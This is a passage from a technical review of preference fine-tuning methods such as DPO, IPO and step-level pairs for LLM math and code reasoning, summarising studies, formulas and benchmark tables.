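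Credit assignment is a problem for rejection fine-tuning too, because a correct solution can contain useless steps. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, give the example of Betty, who wants a $100 wallet. She has half the money, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice that. One solution includes the claim that she needs 100 × 2 = $200 in total, but doesn't use it. It then halves 100 to get 50, subtracts the $45 in gifts, and reaches the right answer, that she needs $5 more. The verifier accepts this solution, so SFT makes the pointless doubling more likely along with the useful steps, and on another problem the model may use the result of such a step in its answer.

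In an experiment, Setlur and colleagues inserted misleading steps into correct solutions. They chose steps after which the model usually failed, but every solution still ended with the right answer. The model they trained on these solutions did worse than the SFT model that had produced them. In ordinary rejection fine-tuning, adding more correct solutions to a fixed set of problems also eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it began to raise the error rate.

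Setlur and colleagues varied the number of training problems in their main experiment. They used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write new problems and solutions modelled on GSM8K and MATH, then trained DeepSeek-Math 7B and Llama 2 7B on them. Rejection fine-tuning did about as well as SFT on twice as many problems. Performance with standard DPO largely levelled off as they added problems, and tuning β could not fully prevent losses in performance. DPO with step-level pairs did as well as SFT on about eight times as many problems.

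Accuracy rose slowly with data, so eight times the data is a smaller advantage than it sounds. The error rate after SFT fell roughly in proportion to *D*<sup>−0.15</sup> on GSM8K and *D*<sup>−0.05</sup> on MATH, where *D* is the number of problems, so eight times as many problems would cut errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. An error rate of 60% on MATH would fall to about 54%. The saving in data is still valuable when new problems are expensive.

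### The link to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to assign credit. Let *Q* be the probability of reaching the right answer after a given step, with some fixed model writing the rest. The advantage *A* of a step is the change in *Q* that it causes:

$$A(\text{step}) = Q(\text{after the step}) - Q(\text{before the step})$$

In the bakery solution, the estimates of *Q* are 0.75 after step 2 and 0 after step 3, so step 3 has an advantage of −0.75. Step 4 has an advantage of 0 because the estimate was already 0. Betty's pointless doubling should also have an advantage of 0, or below 0 if it sometimes misleads the model.

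Advantage-weighted reinforcement learning samples solutions from the SFT model and trains on every step *s*, whether the solution was right or wrong, with a weight that depends on the advantage. If *h* is the question plus the steps so far, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{SFT}}}\Big[e^{A(h,s)/\beta}\, \log \pi(s \mid h)\Big]$$

With β = 0.5, a step with an advantage of −0.75 has a weight of 0.22, a neutral step has a weight of 1, and a step with an advantage of +0.25 has a weight of 1.65. Rejection fine-tuning instead gives every step of a correct solution a weight of 1 and every step of a wrong solution a weight of 0.

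This objective is a weighted SFT loss, so the best model gives each step a probability in proportion to how often it occurs times its weight:

$$\pi^*(s \mid h) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(s \mid h)\; e^{A(h,s)/\beta}$$

DPO's ideal solution has the same form, with the reward in place of the advantage and the SFT model as the reference. Setlur and colleagues use this to prove that the two methods have the same optimum under two conditions. Both steps in a pair must follow the same earlier steps, and the probability of preferring one must increase with the difference in advantage, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Under these conditions, DPO can learn from advantages without computing a weight for each step during training.

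Their experiments only approximate this. For most runs, they took eight wrong solutions per problem, estimated *Q* after each step, and cut each solution off after the first step with the lowest value. They used the truncated solution as the rejected response and a complete correct solution as the chosen one. Training could therefore still make correct steps before the cut somewhat less likely. When they also cut correct solutions after weak steps and added these as rejected responses, errors on MATH fell further at every data size.

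The approach can fail if the SFT model has memorised its training problems. Continuations from a useless step may then still reach the right answer because the model recalls it, so training reinforces the step. In a small path-finding task, step-level DPO sharply reduced test errors when it started from an SFT model that had been trained briefly or stopped at the right time. It did no better than continued SFT when it started from an over-trained model.

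### Critical steps in a newer model

*GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The method finds the step with the highest advantage, where the model's chances improve most, instead of the first fatal mistake. It then samples continuations from that point and pairs a successful one with a failed one, so the two responses are identical up to the critical step. The table gives accuracy in per cent; BBH, MMLU and MMLU-Pro are tests of general reasoning and knowledge.

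| Benchmark | Before | DPO | DPO with critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| MATH-500 | 71.6 | 82.4 | 86.8 |
| BBH | 60.0 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| MMLU | 54.1 | 57.1 | 58.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 38.8 | 48.3 | 51.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 26.7 |

The gains over DPO are consistent, though each AIME gain is only two questions out of 30. Yu and colleagues describe the scores as averages of three runs. But the AIME and MATH-500 scores of every trained model in their comparison, across five training methods, correspond to whole numbers of problems solved. That would be unlikely if they were all three-run averages, so these scores may come from single runs.

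To test whether the choice of step matters, Yu and colleagues sampled new continuations from a random step instead of the critical one, using an online reinforcement learning method. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 79.9%, almost the same as the standard method's 79.6%, compared with 87.9% for the critical step. In a separate survey, 50 students picked the most critical of four steps in each of five solutions. Depending on the solution, 44% to 88% of them picked the same step as the method, compared with 25% expected by chance.

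### When whole-response pairs are enough

The main drawback of step-level pairs is the extra sampling they require. Sampling *k* continuations from each of *S* steps of equal length generates about as much text as *k*(*S* − 1)/2 complete responses. With *k* = 4, that is 8 responses for a solution of five steps and 198 for one of 100 steps. In Hwang and colleagues' GSM8K-scale setup, the search took only 2.7 of 41.2 GPU-hours because the solutions were short and the search could stop at the first pit. Yu and colleagues report that preparing DPO data took about 1.8 times as much computation with their search. For long solutions, they treat groups of steps as one, which reduces the sampling but locates the error less precisely.

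The estimates are also noisy. If the model recovers from a sound but difficult step 30% of the time, four continuations will all fail with probability 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 24%, and the method will wrongly reject the step. More continuations reduce this risk but don't necessarily improve the result. Hwang and colleagues tried 4, 8, 16 and 32 per step with Mistral 7B, and accuracy on GSM8K stayed between 69.9% and 71.0% and was highest at 4. They suggest that a step from which the model rarely recovers is worth avoiding even if it is technically correct. Yu and colleagues saw gains from adding continuations, up to about 12. Their method compares average success rates, which become more precise with more samples, whereas a rule that rejects a step only when every continuation fails will reject fewer steps.

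Models that check their own work complicate the search further. If a model makes a mistake in one step and corrects it two steps later, continuations from the mistaken step may succeed, in which case the method finds no pit there.

It is uncertain how much step-level pairs add to a well-tuned whole-response method. Setlur and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues compared them with plain DPO, which lacks the likelihood term that greatly improved results in Pang and colleagues' experiments. Yu and colleagues provide an indirect test with ORPO, which includes an SFT loss. Excluding AIME, critical steps added an average of 1.5 points to ORPO and 2.7 to DPO. The benefit is thus smaller, but does not disappear, when the loss already favours the chosen response.

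Whole-response pairs are the better starting point when solutions are short, pairs are plentiful, or mistakes usually come in the first step, leaving little correct work to protect. A database query written without reasoning has no steps to search for the error, so adding reasoning is the more natural change to try. Step-level pairs are most promising when wrong solutions contain a lot of correct work, new problems are scarce, and whole-response DPO with a likelihood term has stopped improving.

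## Whether missing human preference labels explain small gains

One explanation for DPO's small gains on tasks with verifiable answers is that these tasks lack the human preferences that Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to use. When people compare two summaries, both may be acceptable, and the comparison adds a judgement of relative quality that neither summary contains. A program that compares two answers to a sum reports only which one is right, and SFT has already trained the model on the right one. DPO after SFT would then mostly repeat what the model has already learned.

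This explanation combines two claims, that a person must supply the label and that a pair must contain information beyond the reference answer. Either can be true without the other. A program that times two correct sorting functions produces a pair with new information but no human label. If the reference answer is "yes", a person who marks "yes" as better than "no" supplies a human label but no new information.

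### Human labels compared with other labels

If DPO's weakness came from a lack of human labels, it should do well against SFT on data that people have labelled. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) compares the two methods on OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta. The training data were about 160,000 response pairs from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dialogue dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful response. SFT used only the chosen responses. A reward model then scored each trained model's responses to 50 harmful and 50 ordinary requests.

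| Training | Harmless responses (%) | Helpful responses (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 22 | 32 |
| SFT | 48 | 56 | 52 |
| DPO | 36 | 46 | 41 |
| SFT, then DPO | 44 | 66 | 55 |

DPO alone trailed SFT by 11 points on average, even with human labels. But the comparison favoured SFT, which made two passes over the data and updated the whole model, while DPO made one pass with LoRA. Pant also found many pairs in which the chosen response seemed as harmful as the rejected one.

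The test is also small. With 50 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 7 points, and the average of the two rates has one of about 5. Adding DPO to SFT produced five more helpful responses and two fewer harmless ones. Pant set the reward cut-offs for "harmless" and "helpful" after inspecting responses. The average reward on harmful requests ranged only from −3.68 to −3.52 across the four models. The study therefore shows only that human labels do not guarantee an advantage for DPO.

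Label noise is a plausible cause of DPO's poor result. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found that, of the preference methods it compared on HH-RLHF, DPO was the most sensitive to label noise. It replaced the original labels with those of a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. When people compared the trained models' responses, DPO did worse with probe labels than with 50,000 original labels, but better than with random ones. IPO, a related preference method, did better with probe labels than with the original ones.

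*RLTHF* (2025) compares human labels with labels from GPT-4o on two datasets. It measures how often another language model preferred the DPO model's responses to the SFT model's, so 50% means no improvement. On HH-RLHF, DPO won 55.7% of comparisons when trained on human labels and 49.2% when trained on GPT-4o's. On summarisation, the figures were 60.2% and 59.2%. The paper's proposed method, which adds human labels to selected pairs, did better than full human labelling on both datasets with 6–7% of the human annotations.

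Human labels thus made a clear difference in dialogue, where the target is human preference and GPT-4o can only predict it. In mathematics, the target is a correct answer, which a verifier checks directly and probably with fewer mistakes than a person would make. None of these studies compares human labels with a verifier's on the same mathematical solutions, but their results give little reason to expect human labels to help there.

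### Six kinds of program-labelled preference

Yin and colleagues tested their prediction that SFT is sufficient where software can verify the best answer. Software labelled the pairs of programs in all six of their tasks, although their title refers to human code preferences. The labels for correctness came from tests. For security, the rejected program had an injected vulnerability, and for clean code it triggered warnings from a style checker. Yin and colleagues count these three tasks as having verifiable best solutions, but not the other three, which rank programs by the number of processor instructions, the number of independent paths through the code, and length.

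The table averages the published results for the six trained models, which have 1 to 7 billion parameters. Security is the share of secure responses on a separate benchmark. The other rows give the share of 500 programming problems for which at least one of five attempts passed all tests and, where relevant, met the extra criterion.

| Task | Before (%) | SFT (%) | DPO (%) | SFT, then DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
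| Correctness | 12.3 | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| Security | 73.0 | 86.8 | 74.6 | 87.0 |
| Clean code | 10.8 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 13.6 |
| Efficiency | 10.5 | 12.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| Simplicity | 4.8 | 15.1 | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| Conciseness | 8.0 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 12.0 |

DPO after SFT lowered the correctness scores of five models and left the sixth unchanged, as Yin and colleagues predicted. Their other prediction, that SFT followed by DPO works best when no verifiable optimum exists, has weaker support. Adding DPO raised conciseness scores slightly but lowered efficiency and simplicity scores.

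The prediction fits the results better on a second measure, the share of correct programs that also meet the criterion. DPO after SFT raised this share from 83.6% to 86.2% for efficiency and from 92.6% to 96.0% for conciseness, with almost no change for simplicity. DPO seems to have produced fewer correct programs, but faster and shorter ones. Yin and colleagues suggest that a lower pass rate explains the drop in simplicity.

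Nobody labelled any of these pairs by hand, so missing human labels cannot explain why DPO helped with conciseness and not with correctness. A better explanation is that the model could learn to write programs shorter than the chosen ones, but could not improve on the correctness of a program that already passed every test. The data may also have put DPO at a disadvantage, because the programs came from human programmers and three larger models rather than from the model being trained, and such pairs are more likely to lower the probability of good responses.

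### Pairs that repeat the answer

The claim about information has more support. When a response is only a label, the right label determines the wrong one, as in the earlier two-label formulas. *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) gives an example from a contest on detecting polarising text. For a model that wrote only the label, DPO after SFT lowered all four reported scores by 0.07 to 0.16 on a 0-to-1 scale. After DPO, a model that wrote reasoning before the label scored 0.08 to 0.11 higher than the label-only model.

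A lack of new information would explain why DPO fails to help, but not why it makes a classifier worse. In another run in the same paper, DPO on 721 pairs cut missed polarising texts from 158 to 64 but raised false alarms from 137 to 274, so total errors rose from 295 to 338. The model labelled more texts as polarising without getting better at distinguishing them from other texts. DPO on a filtered set of 330 pairs reduced total errors slightly, from 295 to 287.

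Feng and Yang tested whether DPO helps more on examples that SFT has not used. They trained GPT-2 to complete sonnets and scored the result by its overlap with the original text. DPO on the sonnets already used for SFT raised the score by 0.19, from 41.75 to 41.94. When they used half the sonnets for SFT and the other half for DPO, DPO raised the score by 0.28 to 41.74, about the same as SFT alone on the full set. Single runs on so few poems cannot establish a difference of 0.1, but the results don't suggest that training on the new sonnets with DPO helped more than training on them with SFT would have.

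### Learning from two weak models

In all these examples, the chosen response is at least as good as the SFT target. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether DPO can improve a model using pairs in which both responses are worse than what the model already writes. They hypothesised that the quality gap between the two responses, which they call the delta, can be enough to improve the model, even if SFT on the chosen response would not help or would harm it.

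They first tested this on an easily counted property, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Preferring two to three reduced it to 1.1, and pairing responses with three headings each left it almost unchanged at 6.1. With DPO, the model had learned the direction of the difference between the paired responses and went far beyond the number of headings in either.

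The main experiment used the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3. In the original recipe, GPT-4o judged responses from many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had one small model write every chosen response and an even smaller model from the same family write every rejected one, with no judge or verifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column averages 11 tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and other skills.

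| Pairs used for DPO | GSM8K: author of chosen responses | GSM8K: trained model | MATH: trained model | Average: trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.0 | 31.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.7 | 81.5 | 40.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 77.7 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 84.2 | 42.6 | 63.0 |

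The best of the cheap datasets matched the original one. The GSM8K results are the clearest support for the hypothesis. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scores about ten points lower on GSM8K than the model being trained, yet training that model to prefer Qwen's responses raised its accuracy by 3.8 points. SFT on the Llama 3B responses lowered GSM8K accuracy, while DPO raised it by 5.5 points. The MATH gains are weaker evidence because some of the improvement could have come from imitating better solutions. The three models that produced the chosen responses scored between 39.6% and 63.1% on MATH, compared with 31.2% for the trained model.

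Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel their best low-cost dataset, which had labelled the larger model's response as better in every pair. GPT-4o agreed with the original labels in 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9%, compared with 63.4% for the original labels, so changing about one label in five made little difference.

Across all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, results improved until the average quality gap between the paired responses reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training with the 72-billion-parameter model's responses as preferred and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model's as rejected made the trained model worse. The log-probabilities of both responses fell, and Geng and colleagues suspect that training had made the model less likely to produce rejected responses that were better than its own.

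They also found that improving the chosen responses beyond the trained model's own level added little. Pan and colleagues disagree, and argue that a larger contrast between chosen and rejected responses helps mainly because it usually comes with a better chosen response. Their GSM8K scores are too close together to settle this for mathematics.

Although its average score improved, the model trained to prefer Qwen 3B's responses over Qwen 1.5B's did worse on six safety tests, where its score fell from 93.2% to 85.5%. Most of the loss was in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Geng and colleagues note that the larger Qwen model is itself easier to jailbreak than the smaller one, so the training pairs favoured the model that was worse at resisting jailbreaks.

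### Why the difference can be right when both teachers are poor

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a classifier that assigns label 1 to an input *x* when the dot product of its weights θ with *x* is positive. The same rule with weights θ* gives the true labels. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and θ*. Accuracy falls linearly from 100% at 0° to 50% at 90°, so accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60% correspond to angles of 36°, 54° and 72°.

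Suppose that the student is 80% accurate, one teacher is 70% accurate and the other 60%. Training raises the log-probability of the better teacher's label, *y*<sub>c</sub>, and lowers that of the worse teacher's label, *y*<sub>r</sub>. For one input, this moves the student's weights in the direction (*y*<sub>c</sub> − *y*<sub>r</sub>)*x*. If the teachers agree, nothing changes. Averaged over all inputs, the direction is

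$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_c - y_r)\,x\big] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}\right)$$

The bracketed vector's component along θ* is cos 54° − cos 72° = 0.588 − 0.309 = 0.279. It is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if both are poor. The rest of the vector comes from the teachers' errors, which do harm if they line up with the student's own errors. But in a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. In this example, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student.

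The proof guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If the teachers' errors are at right angles to each other and to the student's, stopping at the best point raises accuracy only from 80% to about 80.2%, and very long training reduces it to about 57%. If both teachers err in the same direction, still at right angles to the student's errors, most of their errors cancel, and long training raises accuracy to about 85%. Two models from the same family probably share many errors, which may help explain why the gains in practice are much larger than 0.2 points.

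The result does not apply directly to DPO because the loss in the proof has no reference model and does not fade as the margin grows. It does show that a pair can be informative even when neither label is reliable.

### What the correctness label adds

Lee and colleagues applied the idea to Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model that already solved 91.2% of MATH-500. They first compared two sets of response pairs. In one, DeepSeek-R1 wrote both responses, and the label depended on whether the answer was correct. In the other, s1-7B wrote the chosen response and the smaller s1-3B wrote the rejected one, and nobody checked the answers. On the 2024 AIME, s1-7B scores 18.5% and Nemotron-8B scores 61.0%.

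DPO gave similar gains in mathematics with both sets. SFT on the chosen responses improved the model when DeepSeek-R1 had written them and made it worse when s1-7B had. The second set still relied partly on verification, because Lee and colleagues had selected the problems by requiring at least one right and one wrong response from DeepSeek-R1, which excludes very easy and very hard ones.

In the correctness experiment described earlier, DPO raised the mathematics average from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% with all four combinations of right and wrong answers. On science and other technical questions outside the training data, models trained on the two sets with wrong rejected responses scored 57.3% and 57.1%, while those trained on the two sets with right rejected responses scored 56.7% and 56.6%. Correctness seems to matter somewhat, but DPO can improve scores without it.

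It is harder to say how much the correctness label matters. Training on pairs of a right and a wrong answer raised the mathematics average by 1.9 points, while training on pairs of two wrong answers raised it by 0.8. The 1.1-point difference is more than half of the larger gain, so the results do not show that the label is unimportant. The gains are also close to the limit of what the tests can detect. The average covers seven benchmarks, including two AIME papers of 30 questions each, so solving one more AIME question on every attempt would raise it by about half a point.

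Lee and colleagues also used a learning rate of only 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> and picked the best-performing checkpoint of each run. If they used the same benchmarks to choose it, random fluctuation could make all four combinations appear to beat the starting model. If they ordered the pairs of two wrong answers arbitrarily, the gain from those pairs cannot have come from the chosen response being better than the rejected one. Training on the same pairs with the preferred response picked at random would show how much of the gain depends on which response is preferred. Geng and colleagues ran a similar test and found that the order mattered. Training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model raised its average from 63.9% to 64.3%, and reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2%.

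To find out which aspects of the reasoning matter, Lee and colleagues had a language model rate responses from s1-32B and s1-3B on five qualities, then trained on the pairs with the largest differences in each. Training on the best 5,000 pairs worked about as well as training on all 16,500. Selecting for step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before) gave the most consistent results. But 87% of the top 1,000 pairs for step coherence were also in the top 1,000 for the quality of the overall strategy, so the experiment barely separates the two.

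### When DPO learns who wrote the response

Pairs from two fixed models have another weakness, because any consistent difference between the two models' outputs also predicts the label. Curci and colleagues measure this with the formula introduced earlier, which follows from a simple guessing strategy.

Suppose that a feature such as a bulleted list appears in a share *p*<sub>c</sub> of chosen responses and a smaller share *p*<sub>r</sub> of rejected ones, independently. Someone who sees only this feature picks the response that has it, and tosses a coin if both or neither do. The guess is right whenever only the chosen response has the feature, and half the time when the two are alike:

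$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

If the feature is more common in rejected responses, the best strategy is to pick the response without it, which gives the same formula with the sign of the difference reversed.

A dataset can appear unbiased by this measure and still contain strong cues. Suppose the larger model uses lists in 80% of its mathematics solutions and 20% of its answers about code, while the smaller model does the opposite. If the prompts are split evenly between the two subjects, both models use lists 50% of the time overall. The formula then gives an accuracy of 0.5 for the whole dataset but 0.8 within each subject. A language model can identify the subject from the prompt, so it can learn to use lists in mathematics and avoid them in code.

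Curci and colleagues tested five such pairs of authors on OLMo2-1B-SFT, a 1-billion-parameter model. They kept the prompts from the model's original DPO dataset, in which a language-model judge had ranked responses from many models. The table gives changes in percentage points. The average also includes a truthfulness test and IFEval, which checks whether responses follow instructions such as those on format and length.

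| Pairs used for DPO | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | +6.29 | +0.60 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +1.29 | −0.80 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +1.21 | −1.20 | +0.67 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.45 | −0.60 | −0.44 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −0.45 | −1.40 | −0.88 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | +0.91 | −1.60 | −0.53 |

The five fixed pairs averaged the −0.14 points mentioned earlier, even though the model learned to tell chosen from rejected responses more easily than with the original data. Across the models in the study, the share of training pairs with a positive margin was about 27% higher with fixed pairs. Higher learning rates, including one in the range that suited the original dataset, often caused severe losses.

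Length was one obvious cue. The chosen response was longer in 82% of the Qwen3 4B pairs, compared with 55% of the original pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such bias, so Curci and colleagues looked at layout. They trained a simple classifier on 11 features of GSM8K responses, such as bold text and boxed answers. It scored the chosen response above the rejected one 83% of the time when the responses came from one pair of OLMo 2 models, and almost always when they came from another pair of sources.

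To test whether responses from a wider range of models would help, the researchers drew responses from nine models without a judge. The average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2 1.5B, from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5 4B, but fell from 0.14 to 0.06 for Mistral 7B. The judged dataset still produced larger gains for all four, ranging from 0.52 to 3.83 points.

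These averages overstate the case against fixed pairs for mathematics. Across the same four models, the judged dataset raised IFEval scores by an average of 9.5 points, compared with 1.5 for fixed pairs. The average gains were 1.5 and 0.3 points on GSM8K, and 0.8 and 0.7 on MATH-500. Most of the difference was on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Its instructions are often about the form of a response, so learning an author's style should do the most damage there. Using nine authors also did not improve the GSM8K results.

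The two studies of fixed pairs trained different models on different responses, so their results do not directly contradict each other. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777, so DPO could not widen the margin simply by making responses longer. Olmo 3 also improved with pairs from two fixed models. The bias is a risk to check for, but it does not always outweigh the useful signal.

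### Which part of the explanation survives

DPO does not need human labels on tasks with verifiable answers. It has improved models with labels from unit tests, answer checkers, GPT-4o and a rule that favours the larger model. In Pant's experiment, it trailed SFT even with human labels. Human labels are worth paying for when human judgement defines the goal, as in dialogue, but people's preferences do not determine whether an answer is correct.

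The claim about information holds in a modified form. To be useful, a pair has to differ in a way that matters for solving the problem and that SFT has not already taught. A correct label does not guarantee this, as the earlier examples of opposite labels and empty rejected responses show. A pair of flawed solutions can also be useful if the reasoning in one is better.

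## Overfitting to a fixed set of pairs

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs collected before training, and researchers often blame its small gains on overfitting to them. "Overfitting" can refer to three different problems here. The model can keep widening the margin on pairs it already ranks correctly. It can memorise the prompts and responses in a small dataset. It can also keep training against mistakes it no longer makes, because the pairs came from an earlier version of the model.

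Developers can tell these problems apart by plotting the same quantities on the training pairs and on data held out from training.

| Problem | On the training pairs | On held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited margins | Loss approaches zero while the margin keeps growing | Margins on held-out pairs grow too, but accuracy on new problems levels off or falls |
| Memorised prompts | Loss approaches zero | Loss on held-out pairs stops falling and then rises |
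| Outdated mistakes | Loss falls normally | Loss also falls on held-out pairs of the same age, but accuracy levels off |

A real run can combine several of these patterns. Outdated mistakes are the hardest to spot. Suppose a pair for the problem about Natalia's clips rejects a solution that doubles April's sales instead of halving them. After a few hundred updates the model always halves, but it now often stops at 24 without adding the two months together. No pair in the dataset corrects this new mistake, and held-out pairs collected at the same time have the same gap, so the developer has to sample new solutions from the current model to find the mistake.

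### Margins without a limit

The DPO loss on a pair depends on the scaled margin, β*m*. It is 0.693 at a scaled margin of 0, 0.127 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. With β = 0.1, these correspond to margins of 0, 20 and 50. Any pair with a margin of zero or below has a loss of at least 0.693, so when the average loss is 0.007, at most 1% of pairs can have such a margin. Wills and colleagues prove that minimising the loss also maximises the share of pairs with a positive margin. But that share can reach 100% while the margins are still tiny, and the loss keeps falling long afterwards.

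Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the difference in reward between two responses equal to the log-odds of the preference. Raising a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.73 adds about 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 0.99 to 0.996. The pull towards the reference model therefore weakens as preferences become more certain. With a verifier, the preference probability is 1 and the log-odds are infinite, so the best model gives the losing response a probability of zero whatever the value of β.

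A verifier's scores of 1 and 0 correspond to a preference probability of only 0.73. If pairs were labelled with that probability, the loss would be lowest at a scaled margin of 1, which is an unscaled margin of 10 when β = 0.1. Turning the scores into pairs keeps only which answer scored higher, not by how much.

According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the older method of training a separate reward model is less prone to this overfitting because in practice the reward model underfits all-or-nothing preferences. Its rewards stay finite, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model still works. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

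DPO overfitted in an experiment on a toy problem with three possible responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a uniform reference model. The data contained one comparison of each pair, and *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c* and *a* beat *c*. After 18,000 updates, DPO had moved almost all the probability to *a* at every value of β tested.

Language models rarely train for long enough to reach this extreme, and a growing margin is not a mistake in itself when the chosen response is correct. But training continues to change shared parameters after the model has learned what it can from a pair, which can lower the probability of good responses elsewhere. In the database-query experiment with bare queries, for example, the model kept moving away from the reference after its accuracy had peaked.

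### A loss with a target margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed an alternative called identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives the margin a target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β = 0.1 the target is 5, and with β = 0.5 it is 1. Training widens the margin when it is below the target, as DPO does, and narrows it when it is above. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) identifies this as the regularisation that the DPO loss lacks at its minimum.

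The target margin comes from replacing the log-odds with the preference probability, so a response's reward becomes its chance of beating another response drawn at random from the same source. If a share *p* of the responses is correct, and a comparison between two correct or two wrong responses counts as half a win, a correct response has a reward of (1 − *p*) + *p*/2 and a wrong one has (1 − *p*)/2. The difference is ½ for any *p*, and dividing it by β gives the target margin.

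IPO's target margin suits a verifier well. Reinforcement learning with rewards of 1 and 0 has an ideal margin of 1/β. IPO aims for half that, which is the same solution as reinforcement learning with twice the penalty. Under IPO, a model that is right 30% of the time would reach 98% with β = 0.1 but only 41% with β = 1. β therefore controls how far the model moves, as it was meant to in the original derivation of DPO.

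*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO sets the same target for every pair. This strengthens training on pairs whose responses differ only slightly in quality and weakens it on pairs with a large difference. The objection matters for chat, but much less for tasks with verifiable answers, because every pair of a right and a wrong answer has the same difference in reward.

A more serious problem for mathematics is that IPO limits only the ratio between the two probabilities, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 20 and the rejected one's by 25, the margin is 5 and the IPO loss with β = 0.1 is zero. IPO therefore prevents infinite margins but not likelihood displacement.

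Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems. Li ran it on GSM8K with β = 0.1, using the same pairs as for DPO. The table gives accuracy in per cent under strict matching.

| Model size | SFT | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.97 | 33.97 | 34.50 |
| 1.5 billion | 54.36 | 49.08 | 52.24 |
| 7 billion | 76.42 | 83.85 | 81.35 |

IPO led DPO by 3.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters, with each figure averaged over three runs that varied by less than a point. At 0.5 billion the lead was only seven questions, and at 7 billion IPO trailed by 2.5 points. IPO was also among the 20 variants in Li's larger comparison, none of which significantly beat DPO. So IPO has not reliably helped on this task. The runs may have been too short to test its main advantage, since a margin limit of 5 has little effect if the margins never reach it.

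### Many pairs from few prompts

Memorisation affects SFT as well as DPO, as Feng and Yang's paraphrase task shows. After 40 passes over 2,830 examples, the training loss was 0.033, but the loss on the development set was 0.770. That is higher than the 0.693 a model would get by giving both labels a probability of 0.5. The trained model still got 78.7% of the questions right, so the high loss came from giving very high probabilities to its wrong answers. After eight passes over the full 283,011 examples, the two losses were much closer, at 0.200 and 0.280.

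The sonnet experiment by Feng and Yang has no verifier, but it separates the number of pairs from the number of prompts. In each pair, the chosen response was Shakespeare's continuation of a sonnet's first three lines, and the rejected response was a continuation written by the model. The table adds a third, larger set of pairs to the two already described.

| Pairs | Distinct prompts | Already used for SFT | Change in score from DPO | Best epoch |
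|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 97 | Yes | +0.19 | 2 |
| 65 | 65 | No | +0.28 | 4 |
| 325 | 65 | No | 0 | None better than the start |

Only the largest set brought no improvement. It had five rejected continuations for each of the 65 prompts, so each opening and its Shakespearean continuation appeared five times in every pass. Feng and Yang conclude that the extra pairs reinforced a narrow set of prompts without adding useful variety.

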